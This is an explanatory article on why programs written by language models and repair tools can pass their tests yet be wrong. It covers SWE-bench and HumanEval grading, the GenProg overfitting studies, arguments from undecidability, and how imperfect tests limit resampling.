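# When Programs Written by Language Models Pass Their Tests but Are Wrong

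## What does it mean to pass the tests and still be wrong?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and most current ones write code as well as prose. Researchers and companies usually grade that code by running it on some inputs and checking that each output matches the expected one. These tests take little effort and are repeatable, but a program can pass them all and still not do what its user asked for. Researchers in automated program repair, the branch of software engineering that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer, encountered such programs before language models wrote any. They call them plausible but incorrect.

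### Tests, oracles and reference solutions

A *test* runs a program on an input and checks the result. A *test suite* is a set of tests for a program. One small exercise asks for a program that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting positions from zero. The exercise comes with three examples. The list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, a list of five 3s should give 9, and the list 30, 13, 24, 321 should give 0.

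Suppose a program adds up every number in an even position without checking whether the number is odd. It returns the right answers for the first two lists, 12 and 9, but returns 54 instead of 0 for the third. Against a suite made of the first two examples, this program is *plausible*, which means that it passes every test in the suite. It is not *correct*, because a correct program does what its author intended on all the inputs it is meant to handle. Plausibility is always relative to a particular suite. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch may be plausible under a benchmark's own tests and fail a broader set.

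The source of the expected answers 12, 9 and 0 is called the *test oracle*. It can be a person who works out the answers by hand, an assertion already in the code, or a second program that people trust. Adding more tests tries more inputs but doesn't confirm that the expected answers are right.

A *patch* is a change to a program's code, usually meant to fix a bug. A *reference solution* is the human-written program or patch that graders treat as the right answer. When it is a patch, it is also called the developer's fix. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading them, which lets researchers compare systems.

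Comparing a model's code with the reference solution as text is a poor substitute for testing, because infinitely many different programs can do the same thing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) scored a model's programs by textual similarity to the reference and found that the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. Wu and colleagues also cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' patches.

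### The main benchmarks

Defects4J, first published in 2014, is a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the developer's fix and a test suite in which at least one test fails until the bug is fixed. Older repair tools take the suite as input and search for a patch that passes every test, so the tests used to judge the patch have also guided the search.

Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval, in which models write new code instead of repairing existing code. It has 164 hand-written exercises like the one above, each requiring a short Python function, with an average of 7.7 tests per exercise. A function counts as correct if it passes all its tests. The usual score, pass@k, is the estimated share of exercises for which at least one of *k* attempts passes. When *k* is large, plausible but incorrect programs are more likely to raise the score, since only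 one in a hundred attempts, for example, has to pass by chance.

SWE-bench moved the test to large existing programs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the changes that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also altered the project's tests. This left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. Two groups of tests, which the model does not see, then decide the result:

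- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in. They check that the patch deals with the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the developer's fix. They check that the patch leaves existing behaviour alone.

A patch that passes both groups has "resolved" the issue, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people screened. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers labelling each one. They judged whether the issue was too vague to work from and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A serious complaint from any one of the three was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% of the tasks were removed. The developers were not specifically asked to judge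 whether the tests would accept invalid solutions. They could mention this problem in a free-text field, but the screening was not designed to find it, so "Verified" does not guarantee that the tests reject invalid solutions.

### A password that was not a string

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, supplied one of the 500 tasks. Django can open a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database by starting PostgreSQL's own client program, psql, and it has to hand psql the password. It used to do this by writing the password to a temporary file. Bowring, in *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, proposed something simpler: start psql with the Python function `subprocess.run` and pass the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program hands to another when starting it. Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*,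 the change that the project adopted, contains these lines:

```python
subprocess_env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The call to `str(passwd)` matters because environment variables can hold only strings, Python's type for text. If a site's settings give the password as the number 123456, without quotation marks, `str` converts it to a string and psql starts. Without `str`, Python stops with an error.

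The SWE-bench task built from this change is called django-10973. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, an audit of patches from thirty leading coding agents (language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps), found 25 patches for it that leave the conversion out. One came from the agent then at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard:

```python
env = os.environ.copy()
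if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

All 25 pass the original tests. Those tests use the passwords `somepassword`, `some:password` and `sésame`, the last to check accented letters. All three are strings, and `str` returns a string unchanged, so the two versions behave identically on these inputs. The tests run the faulty line, but never on an input that exposes the fault.

The extra test that exposes the 25 patches supplies a number. In outline:

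```python
# original test: passes with or without str()
run({'password': 'somepassword'})   # expected: 'somepassword'

# added test: passes only with str()
run({'password': 123456})           # expected: '123456'
```

Django's tests never start psql. They replace `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that records the password it receives, so the error a real user would see cannot occur in the tests. The added test instead compares the recorded password with the expected one, and the check fails because the number 123456 and the string '123456' are not equal in Python.

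### Four verdicts, two errors

Any grader that accepts or rejects programs can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | rightly accepted | false rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | false acceptance | rightly rejected |

Many papers call the two errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but which error gets which name depends on whether the author thinks of the tests as detecting good patches or bad ones.

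False rejection is the less obvious of the two, but it happens often enough to matter. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, in which the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a sound solution that uses a different name fails before any of its behaviour is tested.

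The two errors push a score in opposite directions and can partly cancel out. If the tests accept 70 of 100 patches, but 14 of those are wrong and 4 of the rejected ones are right, the benchmark reports 70% when the true figure is 60%. False acceptance can be measured in two ways. In this example, 20% of the accepted patches are wrong (14 of 70), and the tests accepted 35% of the wrong patches (14 of 40). Someone deciding whether to trust a patch that has passed needs the first rate, and someone judging the test suite needs the second.

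### Half fixed, or newly broken

A plausible patch can be wrong because it repairs too little, because it breaks something that used to work, or both. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) divides possible inputs into those the program handles wrongly before the patch, I_bug, and those it handles correctly, I_correct. A patch is an *incomplete fix* if it corrects the program's behavior on some but not all inputs in I_bug, and it introduces a *regression* if it breaks the behavior on any input in I_correct.

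Their example is a calculator whose `add(x, y)` function subtracts when x is 10 and adds otherwise. Suppose the test suite has two tests: `add(10, 8)` should be 18, which fails at first, and `add(5, 5)` should be 10, which passes. Here are two bad patches that pass both:

```python
# incomplete fix: add(10, 3) still returns 7
def add(x, y):
    if x == 10 and y != 8: return x - y
    return x + y

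# regression: add(5, 6) used to return 11 and now returns 10
def add(x, y):
    if x == 10: return x + y
    return 2 * x
```

No sensible programmer would write either one, but a search that checks only the two tests doesn't rule them out. Coding agents make subtler mistakes of this kind. In sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, users who defined their own subclass of `Permutation` kept getting plain `Permutation` objects back. The developer's fix replaced the hard-coded class name throughout the code that creates these objects. The *SWE-ABS* audit by Yu and colleagues describes an agent's patch that changed the main constructor but not the internal methods underneath it. The patch fixed the reported fault only for the common ways of creating an object, which were the ones the original tests checked. Other ways, such as operations on existing objects, still lost the user's type.

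SWE-bench's two groups of tests correspond to these two failures. Fail-to-pass tests sample I_bug, and pass-to-pass tests sample I_correct. The first sample is often very small. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so about 60% have just one (though one test may contain several checks). The second sample is larger, with a median of 51 further tests per task, but these come only from the test files that the developer changed (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). A patch could therefore break a feature tested in other files without affecting the score.

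### Three meanings of "solved"

When a paper or leaderboard reports that a model solved a task, it may mean that the model's program passed the given tests, that it behaves like the reference solution, or that it meets the requirement by doing what the person who raised the issue needed. A program can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. If the reference is correct, a program that behaves identically on every permitted input (*semantic equivalence*) also meets the requirement. But a program can meet the requirement without being equivalent to the reference, because a requirement usually allows more than one behaviour. In a task from pytest, a Python testing tool, the developer's fix for a crash cut a displayed value to 42 characters. The issue did not require this limit, and a patch that showed more would have served the user just as well.

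The sympy patch passes the tests but neither behaves like the reference nor meets the requirement. The Django patches also pass the original tests and behave differently from the reference, but whether they miss the requirement is debatable. Yu and colleagues hold that they do, since an environment variable has to be a string. But Bowring asked only for the new function and the new variable, and didn't mention passwords that are not strings. Numeric passwords didn't work before either. The code that Django removed called a text-replacement method on the password, and numbers have no such method, so 123456 without quotation marks would have caused an error. The 25 patches therefore break nothing that used to work, and they do everything the ticket spelled out. They are wrong only if Django ought to accept a numeric password, and the main evidence that it should is the `str` in the developer's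 own fix.

Benchmark reports often blur these distinctions. "If the FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass, this means the edit solves the issue," OpenAI wrote when it introduced SWE-bench Verified, which treats the first meaning as if it were the third. Comparison with the reference is a stricter check, and a computer can do much of it by running both programs on the same inputs and looking for differences. Someone then has to work out what the person who filed the issue wanted in order to decide whether a difference matters.

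## How did program repair discover that most accepted patches were wrong?

In 2012 the developers of GenProg, a tool that repairs C programs, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, for about $8 each. They counted a bug as fixed if the tool found a patch that passed the tests. By that standard, two later tools did about as well. RSRepair fixed all 24 of the bugs its developers tried, and AE fixed 54 of GenProg's 105. In 2015 two groups of researchers checked whether such patches were correct and found that most were not.

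### Change the code, run the tests, keep what passes

GenProg needs a program's source code and a test suite in which at least one test fails. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), describe how it works:

1. GenProg runs the tests and notes which parts of the program the failing ones execute. Those parts are the candidates for change.
2. It creates a batch of random patches. Each one deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program with a mistake in one place often does the same thing correctly in another.
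3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests that pass.
4. It picks patches at random, favouring high scores, then combines and alters them to make the next batch. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

The tests are the only information GenProg has about what the program should do. Some other repair tools used formal specifications, but few existing programs have one. The tests also give the search little guidance. Most of the 105 bugs had a single failing test, so the unrepaired program already passed all the others, and the score couldn't improve until a patch passed every test. RSRepair tried random single edits instead of evolving patches, and its developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg.

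### Patches that failed their own tests

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the published patches, applied them, recompiled the programs and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. They expected every patch to be plausible because the tools were built to accept only plausible patches, but most were not.

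| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 3 |

The problem was in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the results. One of the programs under repair was the interpreter for PHP, a programming language. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran that script on the patched interpreter, so a faulty patch could also affect the script that was checking it. The harness also checked only part of the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, and that part is zero after some crashes as well as after success. GenProg had reported fixes for 28 PHP bugs, but only 5 of those bugs had a plausible patch.

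For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program exited normally but did not check the image it produced. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong output on the test inputs. Apparently, libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. They may have been adequate for people trying to write correct code, but GenProg accepted any patch that passed them.

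### Fixing a feature by removing it

A better harness would have rejected the implausible patches but not the plausible ones, most of which were also wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of code or making a function stop early, as were 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Qi and colleagues explain that the failing test is often the only one that uses a certain feature, so a patch that removes the feature gets rid of the failure without making any other test fail.

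One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. In one test the check reported an overflow when there was none, but no test covered a real overflow. The patches deleted the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code of their choosing.

Long and Martin Rinard, two of the four authors, were developing rival repair tools, so they had some interest in the result. But the verdicts are easy to check, because the team supplied a failing test for every plausible patch they called wrong. The developers' version of the program passes all the tests that the team had to write themselves.

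They then repaired the harness, added these tests to the suites and ran GenProg again on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect, for two of the bugs. After they added two more tests to expose those patches, the tool produced none, so the better tests had stopped the wrong patches without helping GenProg find correct ones.

To see how much the tools gained from their more elaborate searches, the team built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, inserts an early return, or forces a condition to be always true or always false, and it considers fewer than 1,700 patches for each bug. On the 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for 3. AE had the same totals, and GenProg had 18 and 2. Deleting code is sometimes the right fix, and for two of the three bugs Kali patched correctly, the developers had also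 just removed an `if` statement. With test suites like these, a high count of plausible patches didn't show that a tool could repair bugs. Qi and colleagues didn't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they thought its patches could help a programmer find where a bug was.

Later papers often cite this study for a very high overfitting rate. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) gives it as 92% to 98%. Those figures match the share of bugs for which a tool found no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg), which includes bugs with no plausible patch. Among the plausible patches, 89% to 95% were wrong, depending on the tool. The two measures are close here, but they would differ greatly for a tool that produced few patches, most of them correct.

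The result also held for Java programs in a different benchmark. Qi and colleagues cite a study of GenProg, Kali and a third tool on Java bugs from Defects4J. Of the 42 plausible patches examined by hand, only 8 were undoubtedly correct.

### Repair on one suite, grade on another

Qi and colleagues wrote their extra tests after seeing the patches, whereas Smith and colleagues prepared their grading tests in advance. This let Smith's group measure overfitting as machine-learning researchers do, with separate data for training and evaluation. The group included Claire Le Goues, lead author of GenProg's 2012 evaluation, so the stricter testing came partly from the tool's own developers.

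They needed many buggy programs that each had two good, independent test suites. Large open-source projects don't come with those, so the researchers used homework. Their benchmark, IntroClass, has 998 buggy versions of six small programs that students submitted in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The instructor's own solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. For each assignment, the instructor wrote one test suite from the description. The researchers produced the other mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to reach every branch. They took the expected answers from the instructor's solution. Each suite has 6 to 10 tests.

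GenProg and RSRepair then tried to repair the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The researchers gave the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests, and repeated each attempt 20 times with different random choices. GenProg found a plausible patch for 60% of the programs and RSRepair for 57%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. This figure is a share of tests, so it can't be compared with the rates from Qi and colleagues' study, which are shares of patches.

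Patches got better when the tool had more of the instructor's tests, though the trend was statistically clear but weak. Who wrote the tests mattered more. When the researchers swapped the suites, using the generated tests for repair and the instructor's tests for grading, the patches were much worse. Programs that already passed most of their tests gained little from repair, and a patch to one of them was as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

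One student's function for finding the median of three numbers shows how a patch can do harm. It passed five of the six generated tests and failed on the input 2, 0, 1, for which it returned nothing. GenProg removed one of the function's conditions and added this rule:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

This rule returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. It correctly returns 1 for 2, 0, 1, and no other generated test that reaches the rule has a second number smaller than the first. The patched function passes all six tests. But given 6, 2, 8 it now returns 8, and given 8, 6, 2 it returns 2. The median is 6 in both cases, which is what the student's original function returned.

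The students overfitted too. They could submit an assignment as often as they liked and see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but they could not see the tests. Their finished programs often failed some of the generated tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools'. The students had also read the assignment, so a written description of the goal was evidently not enough to prevent overfitting. However, they were beginners writing very short programs, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

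The researchers tried two remedies. They compared patches before and after GenProg trimmed them to the smallest change that still passed the tests, since a small patch has less room for special cases. Trimming made no difference. They also combined several patches for the same bug and took a majority vote on each output, which made very little difference.

### Better searches, same problem

GenProg could only delete and copy code, so perhaps it failed because most correct patches were out of its reach. Long and Rinard tested this idea with their tool SPR. A tool's *search space* is the set of all patches it can produce. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of these patches were in GenProg's search space. But the first plausible patch SPR found was correct for only 12 of the 20 bugs.

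In 2016, Long and Rinard studied these search spaces more closely and found, as Wu and colleagues summarise it, that plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. If one correct patch and 99 wrong ones all pass the tests for a bug, a tool that tries patches in random order and stops at the first one that passes will be right 1% of the time. Enlarging the search space may add a missing correct patch, but it also adds more wrong ones and makes the search longer. In Long and Rinard's experiments, larger spaces often led to fewer correct repairs. Information from outside the tests helped. Their next tool, Prophet, learned from a large collection of human-written fixes what successful patches tend to look like, and tried the most likely patches first. It found correct patches for 14 of the bugs.

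Another family of tools works out what the repaired code must do before writing it. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied Angelix, then the most advanced of these. Angelix picks an expression that is probably faulty, treats its value as an unknown, and calculates which values would make the program pass the tests. It then builds a new expression that produces those values, a step known as *program synthesis*.

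The requirements still come from the tests, although this sounds more principled than trial and error. In an example from Le and colleagues, the new expression has to equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both `y - x` and `x` satisfy this. If y were 5, the first would give 4 and the second 1, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. Angelix chooses whichever is closer to the original code, so it would replace a faulty `x - y` with `y - x`. This choice rests on a sensible guess about how programmers make mistakes.

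Le and colleagues ran Angelix and several variants on IntroClass and on Codeflaws, a set of faulty programming contest submissions. Both benchmarks have a second test suite for grading. According to Ye and colleagues, 73% to 81% of the patches overfitted.

### Two patches to read

By the early 2020s, most researchers in the field assumed that overfitting was keeping repair tools out of practical use, and many were building tools to filter out bad patches. In *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024) asked how much work the bad patches would make for a developer.

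They ran ten repair tools on Defects4J under the same conditions and counted the different plausible patches that each tool produced for each bug. The median was 2. A developer could therefore read both, they argued, and either find a fix or learn that there wasn't one. They concluded that overfitting "might not be as bad as previously thought". They also proposed that any filter should have to beat a developer who picks patches at random. If a bug has N plausible patches and K of them are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch by reading n of them is

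1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two patches, one of them correct, reading both is certain to turn it up. With seven patches, one of them correct, reading two gives a 29% chance.

Seven patches is not an unusual number to consider. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes four of the same researchers, gives more of the 2024 study's numbers. After three hours, the ten tools had produced patches for 155 bugs, with a mean of 6.71 patches per tool and bug. The mean was far above the median because a few bugs had a great many patches. Someone who ran all ten tools would have more patches to read than someone who ran one.

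After removing duplicates, Williams and colleagues had 819 labelled patches from the study's eight-hour runs, covering 92 bugs. Of these patches, 690 (84%) were wrong, close to what earlier researchers had found. Petke and colleagues had shown that the number of patches is usually small, which matters if a competent person is going to read them, but not that a patch which passes its tests is likely to be right.

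Some later work uses their conclusion to support something closer to that second claim. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, generated about 195,000 patches with 13 language models, far too many to check by hand, and used plausibility as their main measure of success. One of their two reasons was a study that found overfitting less serious than people had assumed, almost certainly the one by Petke and colleagues. But that study's argument depends on a developer reading the patches, and Campos and colleagues counted bugs as fixed without anyone reading them.

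Their other, stronger reason is that Ouyang and colleagues had compared plausibility with the verdicts of people who checked patches by hand, and found that the two were strongly correlated. If that holds for newer models, a model with more plausible patches probably has more correct ones too, and plausibility is a reasonable way to rank models. But it doesn't measure how many bugs a model has fixed. Two models could rank in the same order on both measures even if half of each model's patches that pass the tests were wrong.

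## What can passing a finite set of tests show?

The repair studies of 2015 exposed wrong patches by running more tests. A patch that passes the extra tests may still be wrong unless the tests cover every possible input.

### A failure refutes, a pass does not confirm

Suppose the expected answers in a test suite are right and the harness works properly. A program that fails a test is then wrong on at least one input. Passing every test shows that a program handles the tested inputs correctly, but it doesn't prove anything about other inputs. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, pointed out in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that there are none.

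Programs with very few possible inputs are an exception. A function that takes three true-or-false values has eight possible inputs, so eight tests are enough to show whether it is correct. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Functions that take text or lists of any length have infinitely many possible inputs.

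If a test suite leaves some inputs out, it is easy to write a wrong program that passes. The program can store the tested inputs in a table with their expected answers and return zero for everything else. Programmers rarely write code like that, so a pass is usually some evidence that the program is correct. How strong that evidence is depends on what sort of programs the author or tool tends to produce, which we can't learn from the tests.

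### The argument from undecidability

No automatic check can determine for every program whether it is correct, and *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2026) argues that overfitting follows from this fact. On this view, overfitting is "a structural outcome rather than an incidental defect", and better engineering will never remove it entirely.

The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about properties of what a program does, such as correctness, rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

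If a checker could tell, for any program, whether it returns double its input, it could also tell whether any program eventually stops. To find out whether a program Q stops, we would write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then returns double its own input. The new program is correct exactly when Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops, so no such checker can exist. A similar argument rules out a general method for deciding whether a patch is equivalent to the developer's fix. Al-Bataineh concludes that no finite, test-based oracle can establish that a patch is fully correct.

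The theorem is true, but it explains less about overfitting than the argument suggests. "Undecidable" means that no single method can decide correctness for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct. Al-Bataineh lists cases in which a computer can decide correctness, including programs with a finite set of inputs and programs without loops. Patches overfit in those cases too. For example, the calculator with the faulty `add` function has no loop, so a tool could decide whether a patch to it is correct. The two bad patches passed because the test suite was so small, not because of undecidability.

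Al-Bataineh's example mixes two problems. The program returns 0 for any input of zero or less. For a positive input n, it repeatedly halves n if it is even or replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and returns 1 once n reaches 1. The two tests check that 4 gives 1 and that −5 gives 0.

- The program ought to reject inputs of zero or less, but nothing in the tests says so, and one of them even expects the answer 0. Al-Bataineh puts this down to Rice's theorem. However, what is missing is information about the programmer's intention, and a checker with unlimited powers would lack it too.
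- The loop might run forever on some input. An automatic tool for proving that programs stop returned "unknown". This is a real case of the difficulty that Turing identified, at least if the numbers can be as large as you like. With 32-bit numbers there are only about four billion inputs, and a computer could check each one.

The result is little help in estimating how often patches are wrong. Al-Bataineh grants that people can reduce overfitting and that repair tools are useful. He proposes that researchers report the share of possible inputs that nobody has verified, instead of labelling a patch "correct" or "overfitting". When the only evidence is a test suite, that share will be close to 100% for almost any program, good or bad. The measure could help where a formal tool has verified a large part of a program's behaviour, but it can't help anyone choose between two patches that have each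 passed thirty tests.

### How often is a passing output correct?

A pass is evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how strong it is. Let s be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, and assume for now that correct outputs always pass. Let a be the chance that a wrong output passes. Out of all outputs, a share s are correct and pass, and a share (1 − s)a are wrong and pass. So the share of passing outputs that are correct is

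s / (s + (1 − s)a)

Suppose a wrong output passes a test suite one time in ten (a = 0.1), and we run the suite on 1,000 outputs from each of three models.

| Outputs that are correct (s) | Correct and pass | Wrong and pass | Pass rate | Correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 28% | 71% |
| 2% | 20 | 98 | 12% | 17% |

Every row uses the same test suite. The strongest model scores 82% when 80% of its outputs are correct, so a user can trust almost any output that passes. The weakest model's score is about six times too high because five out of six of its passing outputs are wrong. A weak model produces many more wrong outputs, so more of them pass by chance, and it produces few correct ones.

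The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before testing, the odds that an output is correct are s:(1 − s). A pass multiplies those odds by 1/a, which is ten here. For the weakest model, the odds rise from 1:49 to about 1:5. To make its passing outputs as trustworthy as the strongest model's, the tests would have to accept only about one in 2,000 wrong outputs.

GenProg was an extreme case. Its random edits were so rarely correct that most of the patches that passed were wrong, even though the tests rejected nearly everything it tried.

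Tests sometimes reject correct outputs too, but this matters less here. If they reject one correct output in ten, the 71% in the table falls only to 69%.

A bigger complication is that *a*, the chance that a wrong program passes the tests, depends on the model as well as the tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured *a* for 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, using a larger set of tests to decide which programs were wrong. On the original tests, *a* was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, the strongest of the 17. Almost without exception, it was higher for stronger models. The pattern was the same on two other sets of programming tasks.

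This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs tend to fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only in unusual cases that a short test suite leaves out. Language models used as judges can have the same weakness as human-written tests. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used them to judge answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, and found that the judges caught weak models' errors more easily than strong models'.

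So the two effects work against each other. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of its programs right and a weak one 10%. If a were 0.1 for both, 1% of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong, against 47% of the weak model's. With Iyengar's values for GPT-4o and Vicuna-7B, the figures are 3% and 12%. The weak model's passing programs are still less trustworthy, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if a were the same for both. Because a depends on the model, nobody can measure it once for a test suite and keep using that figure as models improve.

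### Drawing until something passes

If a model's first program fails its tests, it costs little to ask for another. *Resampling* means drawing programs from the model until one passes, then submitting that one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that imperfect tests limit what resampling can achieve, though it had looked for a while like a way for cheap models to match expensive ones.

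Consider a single task on which 20% of a model's programs are correct, with a = 0.1 as before. Each draw is independent, so a failed attempt leaves the chances for the next one unchanged. Whether the first pass comes on the first attempt or the twentieth, the program that passes has the same 71% chance of being correct. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't improve what passes. The chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N attempts is therefore

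[s / (s + (1 − s)a)] × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

where q = s + (1 − s)a is the chance that any one program passes. Iyengar proves a more general version, which also covers correct programs that fail and draws from several models.

| Attempts allowed | Some program passes | At least one program drawn is correct | The submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 81% | 67% | 58% |
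| 20 | 99.9% | 99% | 71% |

The third column assumes that the model generates all the programs it is allowed, even after one has passed. With 20 attempts the model almost certainly writes a correct program, but the tests can't distinguish it from the wrong ones that also pass. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will do better than this model, no matter how many attempts this model gets.

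The ceiling matters only once there are enough attempts for a wrong program to pass the tests. Iyengar shows that imperfect tests reduce the chance of success by at most N × a compared with perfect ones, where N is the number of attempts and a is the chance that a wrong program passes. If one wrong program in a thousand passes, the chance of success over ten attempts falls by at most one percentage point.

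### The experiments on HumanEval+ and MBPP+

Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. They chose programs with the original tests, then judged the chosen programs with the much larger suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Removing tasks with inconsistent tests left 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

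The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computing, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues call this share the "false positive rate". Iyengar uses the same name for a, the chance that a wrong program passes, finds that this chance rises with a model's strength, and describes the result as a replication of theirs. But the two papers measure different things. A stronger model's wrong programs pass more often, but a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong because it writes fewer wrong programs.

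Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. One HumanEval exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list, and CodeGen-6B, an early code-writing model, produced this:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The call to `int` cuts off decimals, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests contain only whole numbers, and the program passes them all.

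The researchers assumed that any program that passed the larger suite was correct. They argue that if this is wrong, the true gaps can only be bigger. That is right for each model's own accuracy, which undetected errors can only lower, but it may not hold for the difference between models. If strong models' mistakes are harder to catch, the larger suite will also have missed more of them, and the strong models' advantage could be smaller than it looks.

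### When a wrong answer has a price

So far, a wrong program has counted the same as no program. In real use it is often worse, since someone may install it and find the bug later. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a value of 1, subtracted a fixed penalty for each wrong one, and scored a task at zero if nothing passed. They then looked for the number of attempts with the highest average score, ignoring the cost of computing.

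When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to use the model at all.

Later attempts are less worthwhile than the first because tasks differ in difficulty. A model usually solves the easy ones within an attempt or two, so the tasks still unsolved after several failures are mostly hard, and on a hard task a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If every attempt had the same chance of being right, the hundredth would be as worthwhile as the first.

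Figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, show how fast this happens. The researchers put 58% of tasks in an easy group, where 87% of the model's programs were correct, and 42% in a hard group, where 13% were. About a quarter of wrong programs passed. These figures imply that a program that passes on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 58% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 42% if it comes on the third. With more attempts it approaches 37%, the figure for hard tasks alone.

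The model should stop when submitting another passing program would lose points on average. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and p is the chance that a passing program is correct. Submitting the program then scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 1, p has to be above 50%, so the model should stop after two attempts. If c is 2, p has to be above 67%, and only the first attempt is worthwhile. If c is 10, even the first attempt loses points on average.

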